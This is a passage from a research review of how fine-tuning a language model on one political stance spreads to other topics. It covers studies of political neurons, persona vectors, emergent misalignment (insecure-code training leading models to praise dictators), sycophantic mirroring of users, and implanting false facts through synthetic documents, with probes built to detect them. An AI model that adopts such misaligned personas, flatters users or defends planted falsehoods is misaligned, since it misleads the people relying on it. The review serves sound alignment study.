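| GPT-4.1, academic tone | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4.1, assistant tone | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4.1, academic tone, mixed 1:1 with generic data | −0.02 | +0.10 | |
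| Gemma-3 12B, academic tone | −0.04 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

The first row differs slightly from the headline figures of −0.19 and +0.17 because it averages the paper's separate results for the ten categories.

The assistant tone weakened the spread mostly for the right-leaning data. On criminal justice, the rightward shift fell from 0.32 to 0.11. Tone made little difference in the forced choices, where the right-trained model chose the left-coded option 27% of the time after training on the assistant tone and 23% after the academic one. The left-trained models differed by one percentage point. The friendlier assistant tone may therefore soften how a model expresses its position in prose more than it changes the position.

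For the mixed version, the researchers added 200 generic questions and answers on subjects such as programming and productivity. The left-trained model kept about half its shift and still moved significantly in all 10 categories. The right-trained model moved significantly in only two, the environment and science. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original lean, which the right-leaning examples had to overcome. Part of the original rightward shift may also have been the general drift seen in the balanced model, and ordinary assistant answers may have reversed it.

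The proportion of slanted data alone doesn't predict how far a stance will spread. Chen and colleagues found that 2% slanted data was enough for a stance to spread, which seems to conflict with Graham and colleagues' result. But Chen and colleagues' mixture contained 1,000 plainly partisan examples, five times as many as Graham and colleagues used, and the two teams tested different models in different ways. A developer who mixes in other data to contain spread should also check the trained topic, because the extra data may have weakened the stance everywhere.

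Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, shifted much less than GPT-4.1. The paper calls the result directionally consistent, which is fair for the left-leaning data but doubtful for the right-leaning data, because training on balanced answers moved Gemma further right than training on right-leaning ones did. The forced-choice results are more convincing. Gemma picked the left-coded option 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training. The researchers trained Gemma with LoRA, and its shifts grew with the rank and the number of passes through the data, so the gap between the two models may partly reflect how intensively each was trained.

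### Sports teams and a failed prediction

In both experiments, opinions mostly moved the way a person familiar with American politics would expect. Owen Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* is a counterexample. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the South. Each dataset had just under 100 examples, all using the same question. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative, and chose nine political questions in advance to test this.

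Both models' opinions moved well away from the original model's in similar directions, but neither model's shift was clearly partisan. Each became more supportive of the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and each also supported abortion rights, usually a liberal one. Both often rated their support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 0 out of 9, while the original model's rating was 5.

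Besides the contradictory replies about gay marriage, Terry got explanations in which the model said it had meant a different number, and others that made no sense. The coastal model was the less coherent of the two. The original model could almost always justify its ratings.

Terry suggests two explanations. The original model usually denied having opinions, and training only on blunt preferences may have taught it to express whatever opinions it had. That would fit the ratings for ICE, where a noncommittal 5 became a 0. Alternatively, the models may have lost some of their ability to give consistent answers, in which case the new ratings are largely noise. The dataset could have encouraged this because it paired one question with nearly a hundred different answers. A model lowers its training loss on such data by spreading its probability over many teams, and it may have begun to spread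 its probability on other questions too. Training a third copy on favourite colours would help, because a similar change in its politics would mean that the sports teams were not the cause.

### When noise looks like a change of opinion

Noise can shift a model's answers in a consistent direction. Suppose a model always rates its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, and then damage from training makes it choose a number from 0 to 9 at random. Its average falls to 4.5, which looks like a large move to the right on a political scale, although the model has acquired no conservative opinion. Most of the models in these experiments initially leaned left, so noise would tend to move them right on many topics at once, just as spread from right-leaning training would. In Jo's survey experiment, raising the temperature had a similar effect.

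Noise pulls an average toward the midpoint but not past it, so a shift that crosses the midpoint or moves further from it is much better evidence of a new stance than a shift toward it. After right-leaning training, GPT-3.5 scored above zero on every untrained topic where the direction of its answers is clear, and GPT-4.1 chose the right-coded option 77% of the time. Both results meet this standard. Llama trained on right-leaning immigration answers doesn't meet it, because on the other five topics it ended between −0.25 and −0.06, where a model with no consistent view would also end up.

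Graham and colleagues point out that nearly all their models still solved grade-school maths problems as well as before, which rules out a general collapse in ability but not unstable opinions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compared training on insecure and secure code, and tested how consistently four models answered the same moral questions when asked ten times in each persona. By a measure based on how much repeated ratings vary, consistency fell by 60% on average even after training on secure code, and by 75% after insecure code. Yet the models trained on insecure code showed no detectable loss on a broad knowledge exam.

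When ratings varied after training on secure code, they mostly differed by one point, but after training on insecure code, many differed by two or more, enough to change the answer's meaning. The insecure-code models learned bad coding habits rather than opinions, so the size of these differences may not carry over to models trained on a stance. A study of spread still needs to ask each question repeatedly and include a neutral control, because a model's average rating and maths score can both look normal while its opinions vary widely.

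### What a consistent shift shows

Consistent spread to other topics is good evidence against the simplest of the four explanations for the chatbot's "yes", that it learned a stock phrase. Learning a phrase about scarce road space can't give a model a view on prisons, and the country fan's answers contained no arguments about crime for the model to repeat. The forced choices are also evidence against this explanation, because the model picks from given options instead of wording its own answer.

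A model can learn something broader than a phrase from training without learning a political outlook. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes three things that training might instil and how each would affect the model's other answers. A loose association should change them in no consistent direction. A register, or manner of speaking, should move all positive beliefs together or all negative ones together. A particular belief should mainly move answers in its own area. The paper tests this with beliefs about oneself, such as one's worth and competence, but the distinction is just as useful for politics.

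Terry's sports models look most like the first case. The models from Chen and colleagues and Graham and colleagues clearly have a direction, but a single left-right scale can't distinguish between the other two cases. A model that has learned to sound like a conservative economist may score as right-leaning on everything. Graham and colleagues' food safety experiments show that a manner of speaking can affect answers on unrelated topics. They rewrote accurate safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content the same. A model trained on this text scored much higher for unscientific thinking, even on questions about hobbies, where its score rose by 0.27.

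For the transport company, useful test topics are pairs on which a consistent supporter of the charge should give opposite answers, such as carbon taxes and a new motorway through the centre. A chatbot that has learned to favour less driving will support the taxes and oppose the motorway, but one that has only learned to endorse transport schemes will support both.

An average shift doesn't show whether opinions move together from one situation to the next. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured both. Their first measure divides each other value's shift by the size of the trained value's shift, which is the centrality ratio before averaging. Their second measures whether two values rise and fall in the same scenarios, across thousands of everyday ones. Prompts that steered two models away from valuing power produced almost the same change, 0.11 and 0.12, but the second measure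 was 0.09 in one model and 0.14 in the other. Even 0.14 is weak, since by the paper's formula it corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.05 between any two values.

Chen and Shen also compared two training methods on a small Qwen model and concluded that DPO achieves its gains with more coupling than supervised fine-tuning. The detailed results don't allow a fair comparison, because supervised fine-tuning never moved the target value by more than 0.03 in the intended direction, while DPO moved it by up to 0.125.

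A stance that spreads widely isn't necessarily strongly held. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* cut spread by 20% on average, while preserving the effect on the trained topic, by suppressing a small share of the model's internal units. The stance on one topic therefore doesn't seem to depend on all the others. The few-shot results are stronger evidence, because five left-leaning economics examples in a prompt moved GPT-4.1 on criminal justice as far as fine-tuning did, and that shift lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. A model that has taken on a role can change its answers on ten topics at once, and may abandon the new answers just as quickly when a user objects.

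## Why a narrow stance spreads

The transport company's 200 answers contain nothing about prisons or gun laws. If training on them still shifts the chatbot's answers on those subjects, as partisan training did in most experiments, something inside the model must link the topics. There are three main explanations for this link.

People who support one policy tend to support certain others, so those opinions often occur together in the text a model learns from. The model may represent them with some of the same internal features. If so, training that changes one opinion also changes the others, and the change should be largest in the opinions that share the most features with it.

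Alternatively, the model may infer what kind of person would write the training answers. Two hundred answers in favour of the charge might suggest an urban environmentalist, and the model may begin to answer every question as that person would. The tastes it expresses and its manner of speaking should then change along with its stated political opinions.

Finally, training on opinionated answers may make an assistant less neutral and expose leanings it already had. If so, its opinions on untrained topics should shift toward those leanings, whatever the slant of the new data. Most models lean left, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 moved right on untrained topics after right-leaning training, so lost neutrality can't be the whole explanation.

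### Political neurons

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, first posted in August 2025, provides the most direct evidence for shared features. The researchers looked for neurons (single units in the model's feed-forward layers) that respond differently after left-leaning training than after right-leaning training. A neuron's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to the text.

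For each of the six IdeoINST topics, they trained one copy of a model to the left and another to the right. They ran both copies on the same questions and answers, and gave each neuron a score:

score = √(mean of (a_right − a_left)²)

Here a_right and a_left are the neuron's activations in the two copies, and the mean covers every token of the answers. The researchers kept the neurons with the highest scores, using a 5% threshold. Neurons that passed for all six topics counted as general, and those that passed for fewer counted as specific to each topic they passed for. General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%.

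These figures probably add up to 5% only because of the threshold. The split is more informative, since about 87% of the neurons that stood out on one topic stood out on all six. Some of these neurons may vary a lot after any fine-tuning. Comparing copies trained on formal and casual answers would show how many are specifically political.

The researchers then used activation patching. While the untouched model answered a question, they replaced the activations of one set of neurons with those from the right-trained copy. Patching the general neurons moved Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the right across topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic clearly moved answers on that topic but had little effect on the others. The pattern was similar in a smaller Llama and two Qwen models.

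This shows that the general neurons can carry a trained stance from topic to topic. The patched activations came from a model that had already shifted right, so the result doesn't show that these neurons encoded a political outlook before training. The experiment also couldn't detect a loss of neutrality, because the prompt required the models to convey a leaning and the judge could only label answers as left or right.

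### Freezing the general neurons

If general neurons cause the spread, preventing training from changing them should reduce it. The researchers' method, InhibitFT, finds these neurons, sets their weight updates to zero and trains the rest of the model as usual. They measured spread as the typical distance between a model's stance before and after training on the five untrained topics:

spread = √(mean of (stance after − stance before)²)

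The table averages their results over the six training topics, all with right-leaning data.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Reduction from ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 35% |

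The paper reports a reduction of about 20% for every model, but this is the absolute drop, about 0.20 on the stance scale, and the relative reduction is larger. For Llama-3.2-3B, the detailed results show an absolute drop of only 0.15.

Freezing random neurons made little difference or slightly increased the spread, so the choice of neurons matters. With InhibitFT, the stance on the trained topic still shifted about as much as usual. But overall, at least 60% of the spread remained in every model, and the benefit varied by topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, InhibitFT cut the spread by 49% after training on crime but by only 8% after training on science.

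Freezing more neurons also made the method less effective. When Llama-3.1-8B learned from the crime data, spread rose from 0.43 at a threshold of 5% to 0.70 at 25%. The looser threshold only adds neurons to the general set, so it should have blocked at least as much of the spread. The general neurons are therefore only part of the cause. The researchers think the looser threshold separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. Another possibility is that training produces the same broad shift in a different way when enough neurons are frozen.

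### One partisan direction or several

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons, that separates the two American parties. She recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it read 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of 32, a random Republican tweet scored higher along one direction than a random Democratic tweet about 94% of the time.

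Tam then pushed the model's activations along this direction as it completed 150 prompts on contested issues. The model generated text describing Medicare for All as fairer and more effective when pushed left, and as a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right. One direction affected the model's output on many issues, which is good evidence for shared features.

Some completions, however, look more like impersonation. In the attack on Medicare for All, the model quoted a Republican congressman, apparently inventing the quotation. When Tam pushed the model left on expanding the Supreme Court, it had Barack Obama call the idea a "grave threat" to democracy, a view more common among Republicans. The push had produced a Democratic speaker but not a typically Democratic position. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

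A single left-right direction is also too simple to describe a model's political opinions. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social opinions. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the directions for economic equality, a left-wing position, and civil authority, a right-wing one, had a similarity of 0.85. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17, and the four dimensions were mostly distinct.

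Most of the political neurons are in the top layers, and most of those respond to all six topics. This is unexpected if opinions separate in the later layers, because shared features there should then cause little spread. However, Hu and colleagues compared how an unmodified model represents left-wing and right-wing statements, while the neuron study compared models after training. Fine-tuning may therefore link opinions that the original model keeps apart.

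### The model as a character

Most evidence that models infer a speaker comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then praised dictators. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, so that it no longer implied a malicious author.

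Researchers study such characters with persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method. They prompt a model to act out a trait, such as being evil, and then its opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers:

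v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Adding a multiple of a trait's vector v to the activations as the model writes strengthens that trait without changing any weights. In the open model OLMo-3, some of these vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen a character that the model already represents instead of building one from nothing.

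Misalignment training seems to change the persona a model adopts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and steers a model toward misconduct. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that misalignment training in four models strengthens features for deception and sarcasm and weakens those for the assistant's identity. The weakening also fits the idea that fine-tuning erodes behavior the model learned earlier, so both explanations may be partly right.

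*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether a persona causes the spread. Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. Nadaf used the differences in activation to find a small set of persona directions that were largely the same across four unrelated topics. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

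This is strong causal evidence, though from one model. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow misconduct in its training data, so the experiment doesn't show how to train the narrow behavior without the broader misalignment. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the finding that presenting insecure code as teaching material reduces misalignment. On the standard questions, the models trained on the teaching version gave at least as many misaligned answers as the others.

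### Why training finds the broad solution

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and stay careful about everything else. Graham and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Soligo and colleagues, who showed that it is easier for the model to generalise broadly by changing its persona. One plausible reason is that a narrow solution has to change the answers on one subject and preserve those on all others, but the training examples cover only the subject being changed. If the model already represents a reckless adviser, strengthening that representation may be simpler than learning to be reckless about medicine alone.

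Experiments on unsafe advice suggest that narrower solutions exist but that ordinary training tends to miss them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them on others. The rates inside and outside the training subject followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

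Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, and β measures how quickly the behaviour increases outside the subject as it increases inside. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced spread mainly by weakening the trained behaviour. Choosing which layers to train could change β. When the trained behaviour was unsafe medical advice and the spread was measured on home repairs, β was 0.63 if only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 if only the last three were.

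Sycophancy spread almost one for one, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. An opinion about congestion charges may or may not spread in the same way. If it does, training only the last layers might not keep it from spreading, given where the political neurons are.

### What carries over to opinions

Persona vectors, Nadaf's intervention and Soligo and colleagues' result all concern misconduct or general traits such as humour. The evidence on political opinions comes from the neurons, the partisan directions and the spread between topics. Nobody seems to have repeated Nadaf's experiment with a political persona.

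Graham and colleagues trained a model on a country fan's answers about music, and its political opinions moved right. This is the closest political evidence that a narrow stance spreads because the model adopts a persona. But country music and conservative opinions also occur together in ordinary text, so features shared by the two could produce the same shift without a persona.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models trained to handle harassment and illegal requests according to different ethical principles. The models also became safer in categories absent from their training, though how much depended on the principles. This fits the idea that a model takes on an ethical character, although safer behaviour isn't the same as a moral opinion.

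There is less evidence for lost neutrality, but this explanation would account for why *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* found similar political shifts in the coastal and Southern models, since both learned to state preferences bluntly.

Hu and colleagues found a possible tendency toward neutrality in Mistral-7B. They pushed the model to the political right and examined which word each layer favoured when the model assessed a tax on the rich. The layers moved toward "negative", but the last two switched to "subject", which could begin a reply that the question is subjective. If training weakened only this final step, the model would start to state leanings that had not previously appeared in its answers. This evidence comes from one question, however, and the researchers had induced the leaning themselves.

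### Surface preferences and deeper values

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against the idea that models learn the values behind their training answers, though the wide spread of a stance might suggest that they do. The study showed models a series of choices by an imaginary user, in which a deep value always came with a superficial preference. For example, the user might always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice.

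The test then swapped the pairings, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The first answer follows the value and the second follows the style. Nine models, all released by April 2025, followed the value in only 30% of trials. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

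When the researchers named the values and asked which option matched, the models answered accurately, so the low rate doesn't mean they couldn't recognise the values. The examples supported the values and the style equally, so following the style wasn't strictly a mistake. The result shows which pattern models tend to follow when both fit.

A difference in method may explain part of the contrast with ideological spread. Ashkinaze and colleagues put their examples in the prompt and asked about another person's choices, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's own answers. Method can't explain the whole contrast, because a few left-leaning economics examples in a prompt also shifted GPT-4.1's answers on other topics.

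A better explanation is that the experiments on political spread rarely separate values from style. A right-leaning economics answer has right-leaning arguments, vocabulary and tone, and any of these could suggest a conservative speaker. A model can therefore extend a stance to many other topics without having learned the value behind it. Graham and colleagues found weaker spread from answers written in an assistant's tone, which fits this explanation, although the forced choices show that more than tone had changed.

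The transport company could use preference pairs to test whether a chatbot has learned the stance or the style. In training, the better answer would always support the charge in formal language, and the worse one would oppose it informally. The company would then test the chatbot with an informal answer in favour of the charge and a formal one against it. A chatbot that prefers the formal answer has learned the style better than the stance.

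### Predicting where a value will spread

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, October 2026) tried to predict, before training, how a stance would spread. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude and trained four models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using DPO and supervised fine-tuning. They then tested each model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

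They measure spread as the share of the possible change that occurred. Suppose a model follows a value in 60% of scenarios, and training on a different value raises this to 80%. The spread is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. If the rate instead fell to 30%, the spread would be −0.5, because it fell by 30 of a possible 60 points.

Similarity between written descriptions of two values hardly predicted how much training on one affected the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal representations of the values predicted it much better, at 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effect of training isn't. For example, training on honesty may affect loyalty more than the reverse.

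A developer therefore can't reliably predict side effects by reading a list of values. The internal measures are useful but leave most of the variation unexplained. They also don't show why values spread, since two values could have similar representations because they share features or because the same type of speaker tends to hold both. Developers can apply a similar measure to individual training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes using persona vectors to flag examples likely to change a model's character.

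Liu and colleagues also trained models on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when the values in the set had more similar internal representations (correlation 0.43). This is an early sign that closely linked values are harder to change.

### Telling the explanations apart

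The company could train two chatbots on the same answers in favour of the charge, attributing them to a free-market economist for one chatbot and to an environmental campaigner for the other. It would then ask both chatbots about private toll roads and carbon taxes without naming an author. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this test and two others.

| Test | Shared features | Inferred speaker | Lost neutrality |
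|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers, different named authors | Same shifts | Shifts match each author's views | Same shifts, toward original leanings |
| Opposite stances on the charge | Opposite shifts | Opposite shifts | Same shifts, toward original leanings |
| Blunt answers about favourite colours | Little political shift | Little political shift, unless the colours suggest a party | Fewer neutral answers on politics |

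Getting the same answers from the two chatbots in the first test wouldn't quite rule out an inferred speaker. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under different system prompts. The further a prompt took the model from its default persona, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they used. A chatbot might therefore learn the campaigner's views but express them only when the campaigner is named, so the company should test it with and without the name.

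Another test would spread the same number of examples over four topics. Nadaf found that spreading bad advice over four subjects caused more misalignment than the separate effects combined would predict. Consistent answers on several subjects give more evidence about their author than answers on one, so the same result with political data would support the explanation that the model infers a speaker from the examples.

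## Whether the stance resists argument and contrary instructions

If the transport company's chatbot is only playing a supporter of the congestion charge, a single objection from a user may make it abandon that stance. The company can test this by arguing with the chatbot. But models also abandon opinions that nobody set out to train, so the company needs to know how the model responded to argument before fine-tuning.

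### How easily untrained opinions give way

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user and press 13 assistants on 38 topics, including abortion, a wealth tax and homeopathy. Each conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese and lasted five turns. The simulated user kept asking for the assistant's opinion in half of the conversations, and debated the topic without ever asking for it in the other half. A judge model then labelled the position in the assistant's last answer.

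An assistant counted as mirroring the user if it ended up agreeing both with a user who supported a claim and with a user who opposed it. The median assistant did this on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion, and on 79% when the user argued instead. The paper describes the second rate as two to three times the first, but the ratio of these medians is about 1.6.

The judge also labelled every turn in 289 of the conversations, and the assistant's position stayed the same throughout in only 31.5% of them. In 49%, the assistant started out neutral or declined to answer, then ended up on one side, so most of the instability came from assistants giving up their neutrality rather than a position they had already taken.

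In a separate test, the researchers took 200 cases in which an assistant had picked a side with an undecided user, and had a new user argue for the other side. The assistants switched sides 71% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 played the new user, and about 59% of the time when two weaker models did. Switching rates varied more between assistants than between the models arguing with them. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 switched in only 6% to 27% of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick switched every time Opus argued with it.

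If the company built its chatbot on a model like Llama 4 Maverick, the chatbot might drop its new stance when challenged, however well the training had worked. A fair comparison would challenge the model before fine-tuning on an opinion it already held about as consistently as the chatbot holds the new one. Each challenge should be run several times, because two identical runs in this study gave the same verdict only 79% of the time.

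The company should also test with users on both sides. On about a fifth of the debate topics, Haiku opposed whichever side the user took. A model that does this would look very firm if the company tested it only with opponents of the charge.

### Whether certainty predicts resistance

In people, certainty usually makes a one-sided attitude harder to change. The evidence for this in models is weaker and depends on how researchers measure certainty.

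Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer over four turns. The models initially stated lower confidence in the answers they later abandoned, and that confidence fell further before they changed their answers, so low confidence is a useful warning that an answer may change.

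Asking a model how confident it is can weaken its resistance. When the models had to give a confidence score with every answer, their average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. Two of the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, mostly did become more resistant. Testers can avoid affecting the result by asking for confidence in a separate copy of the conversation.

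Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, also measured certainty from the probabilities behind the answers. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then read a counterclaim. The source of the counterclaim ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. Both had four levels, which the researchers used to calculate how easily a model moved:

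trust elasticity = shift toward the counterclaim / (authority level × evidence level)

A two-point shift after a level-2 source cites level-2 evidence gives a value of 0.5. A high value means the model shifted a lot for a weak reason.

In Qwen, the size of this elasticity correlated at 0.18 with the gap between the model's stated confidence and the concentration of its probabilities. In Llama, it correlated at 0.19 with how much the entropy of the answers changed during the challenge. Each measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and neither correlated significantly with elasticity in the other model. The Llama measure also requires the answer after the challenge, so it can't predict resistance in advance.

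The content of the claim mattered more. Every model moved least on claims that were clearly false. Qi and Lerman describe elasticity on these claims as near zero in all four models, but this understates Llama's elasticity, which averaged 0.26. That was higher than GPT-4o's average on claims that were only overstated or too absolute.

Brockers and colleagues found a stronger link between entropy and more variable shifts, with correlations from 0.38 in Llama to 0.95 in Qwen, but this link doesn't predict how far a model will move. None of these measures can replace a test that challenges the model.

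### How firmly models hold implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues ran unusually thorough tests of this kind on false facts they had implanted in Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. They wanted to measure belief depth, which combines how far a fact generalises, how well it withstands scrutiny and whether the model represents it internally like genuine knowledge. Their 24 facts fell into four grades of plausibility.

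| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Conflicts with reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Conflicts with science, on inspection |
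| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Conflicts with basic science |

The researchers compared three ways of implanting each fact: prompting, direct editing of the model's weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts that asserted the fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit to change selected weights so that, for example, the model would give 450°F instead of 350°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.

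The first tests measured generality, or whether the models used a false fact in other tasks. The models had to complete practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, answer questions about the fact's consequences, and make estimates that depended on it indirectly. Prompted models and document-trained models both used most of the false facts, while directly edited models mostly failed to. These tests therefore couldn't distinguish a document-trained model from one that was following a prompt.

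Prompted and document-trained models responded differently to three challenges. The first was an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles because the model had just been fine-tuned on something false. The second was a request to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact. The third was a four-turn debate in which Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, but document-trained models usually kept it unless it was egregiously false. In the debates, document-trained models often tried to persuade Claude by citing supporting details from the invented world in their training documents.

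Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the facts and had it reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early on. When it was asked about cakes, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

After training on the inverse cube law, Llama used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Using only one type of test could therefore have made the belief look deep or shallow, depending on the test.

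The results for the most recent events are weaker evidence that training made the facts resistant. The researchers chose surprising real events and implanted versions in which these didn't happen, and the original model often treated those versions as more plausible. The judge's scores also left out ambiguous answers, so a model that moved from a firm answer to an ambiguous one may not have lost any points.

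### What the probes add

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. When they applied it to the implanted facts, it usually classified the false version as true and the real one as false, in both prompted and document-trained models, except for the most egregious facts. But the prompted models had often abandoned the false version when challenged, so the probe's result is poor evidence that a belief will resist argument.

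In a harder follow-up test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained an adversarial probe to find any single direction in the activations that separated false statements from true ones. They trained it on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe detected most of the false facts from the documents, but missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

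A model may represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the researchers think the probe may have relied on this difference.

These experiments tested factual beliefs, and Slocum and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to beliefs about what is good or right. A truth probe has no obvious equivalent for claims like "the city should charge drivers", because there are no agreed right answers to train it on. The company could instead train a probe on policies that the starting model consistently supports or opposes, then check whether the probe classifies the congestion charge as supported or opposed. This would show whether the model represents its new stance in the same way as its older ones.

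A stance could be easier to defend than a false fact, because the facts that failed contradicted basic knowledge and support for a congestion charge does not. But it could also be harder, because a user can make good arguments against the charge and assistants often learn to acknowledge both sides. The company's 200 answers also contain far less supporting detail than 40,000 documents, so the chatbot has less to cite in support of its stance.

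### Telling a persona to break character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested whether models keep their trained personas when told to stop pretending. They gave three small open models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, and described each persona in about ten first-person statements. Another model answered prompts in character, and the researchers used DPO to train the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they used this text for supervised fine-tuning.

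The researchers compared this training with a system prompt describing the persona and with activation steering by persona vectors. They gave each version 500 prompts with instructions such as to ignore any role-play and respond from its "real identity". They then used a separate classifier to predict which of the 11 personas each answer reflected.

System prompts were particularly fragile, and models given them often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning had the best average across the three models, and the full procedure did better than its DPO stage alone.

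In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it identifies every persona correctly. It also shows how often a judge model found the trained persona's answers more coherent than those from the other two methods.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
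|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Follow-up in character, DPO stage only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Follow-up in character, full training (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

These results are evidence against the idea that a trained persona is only a role the model will drop on request. The training seems to have changed how the model answers by default, and a claim about behaviour doesn't depend on whether that default is a "real" identity.

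But most of these personas are ways of speaking. Maiya and colleagues say that their training changes manner more than content. In their example, several personas refuse to help a user buy steroids, each in its own voice. The classifier would give a top score to a chatbot that kept a campaigner's tone while conceding every point about the congestion charge, so the company would need to score each answer's position separately from its style.

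### Opinions without reasons

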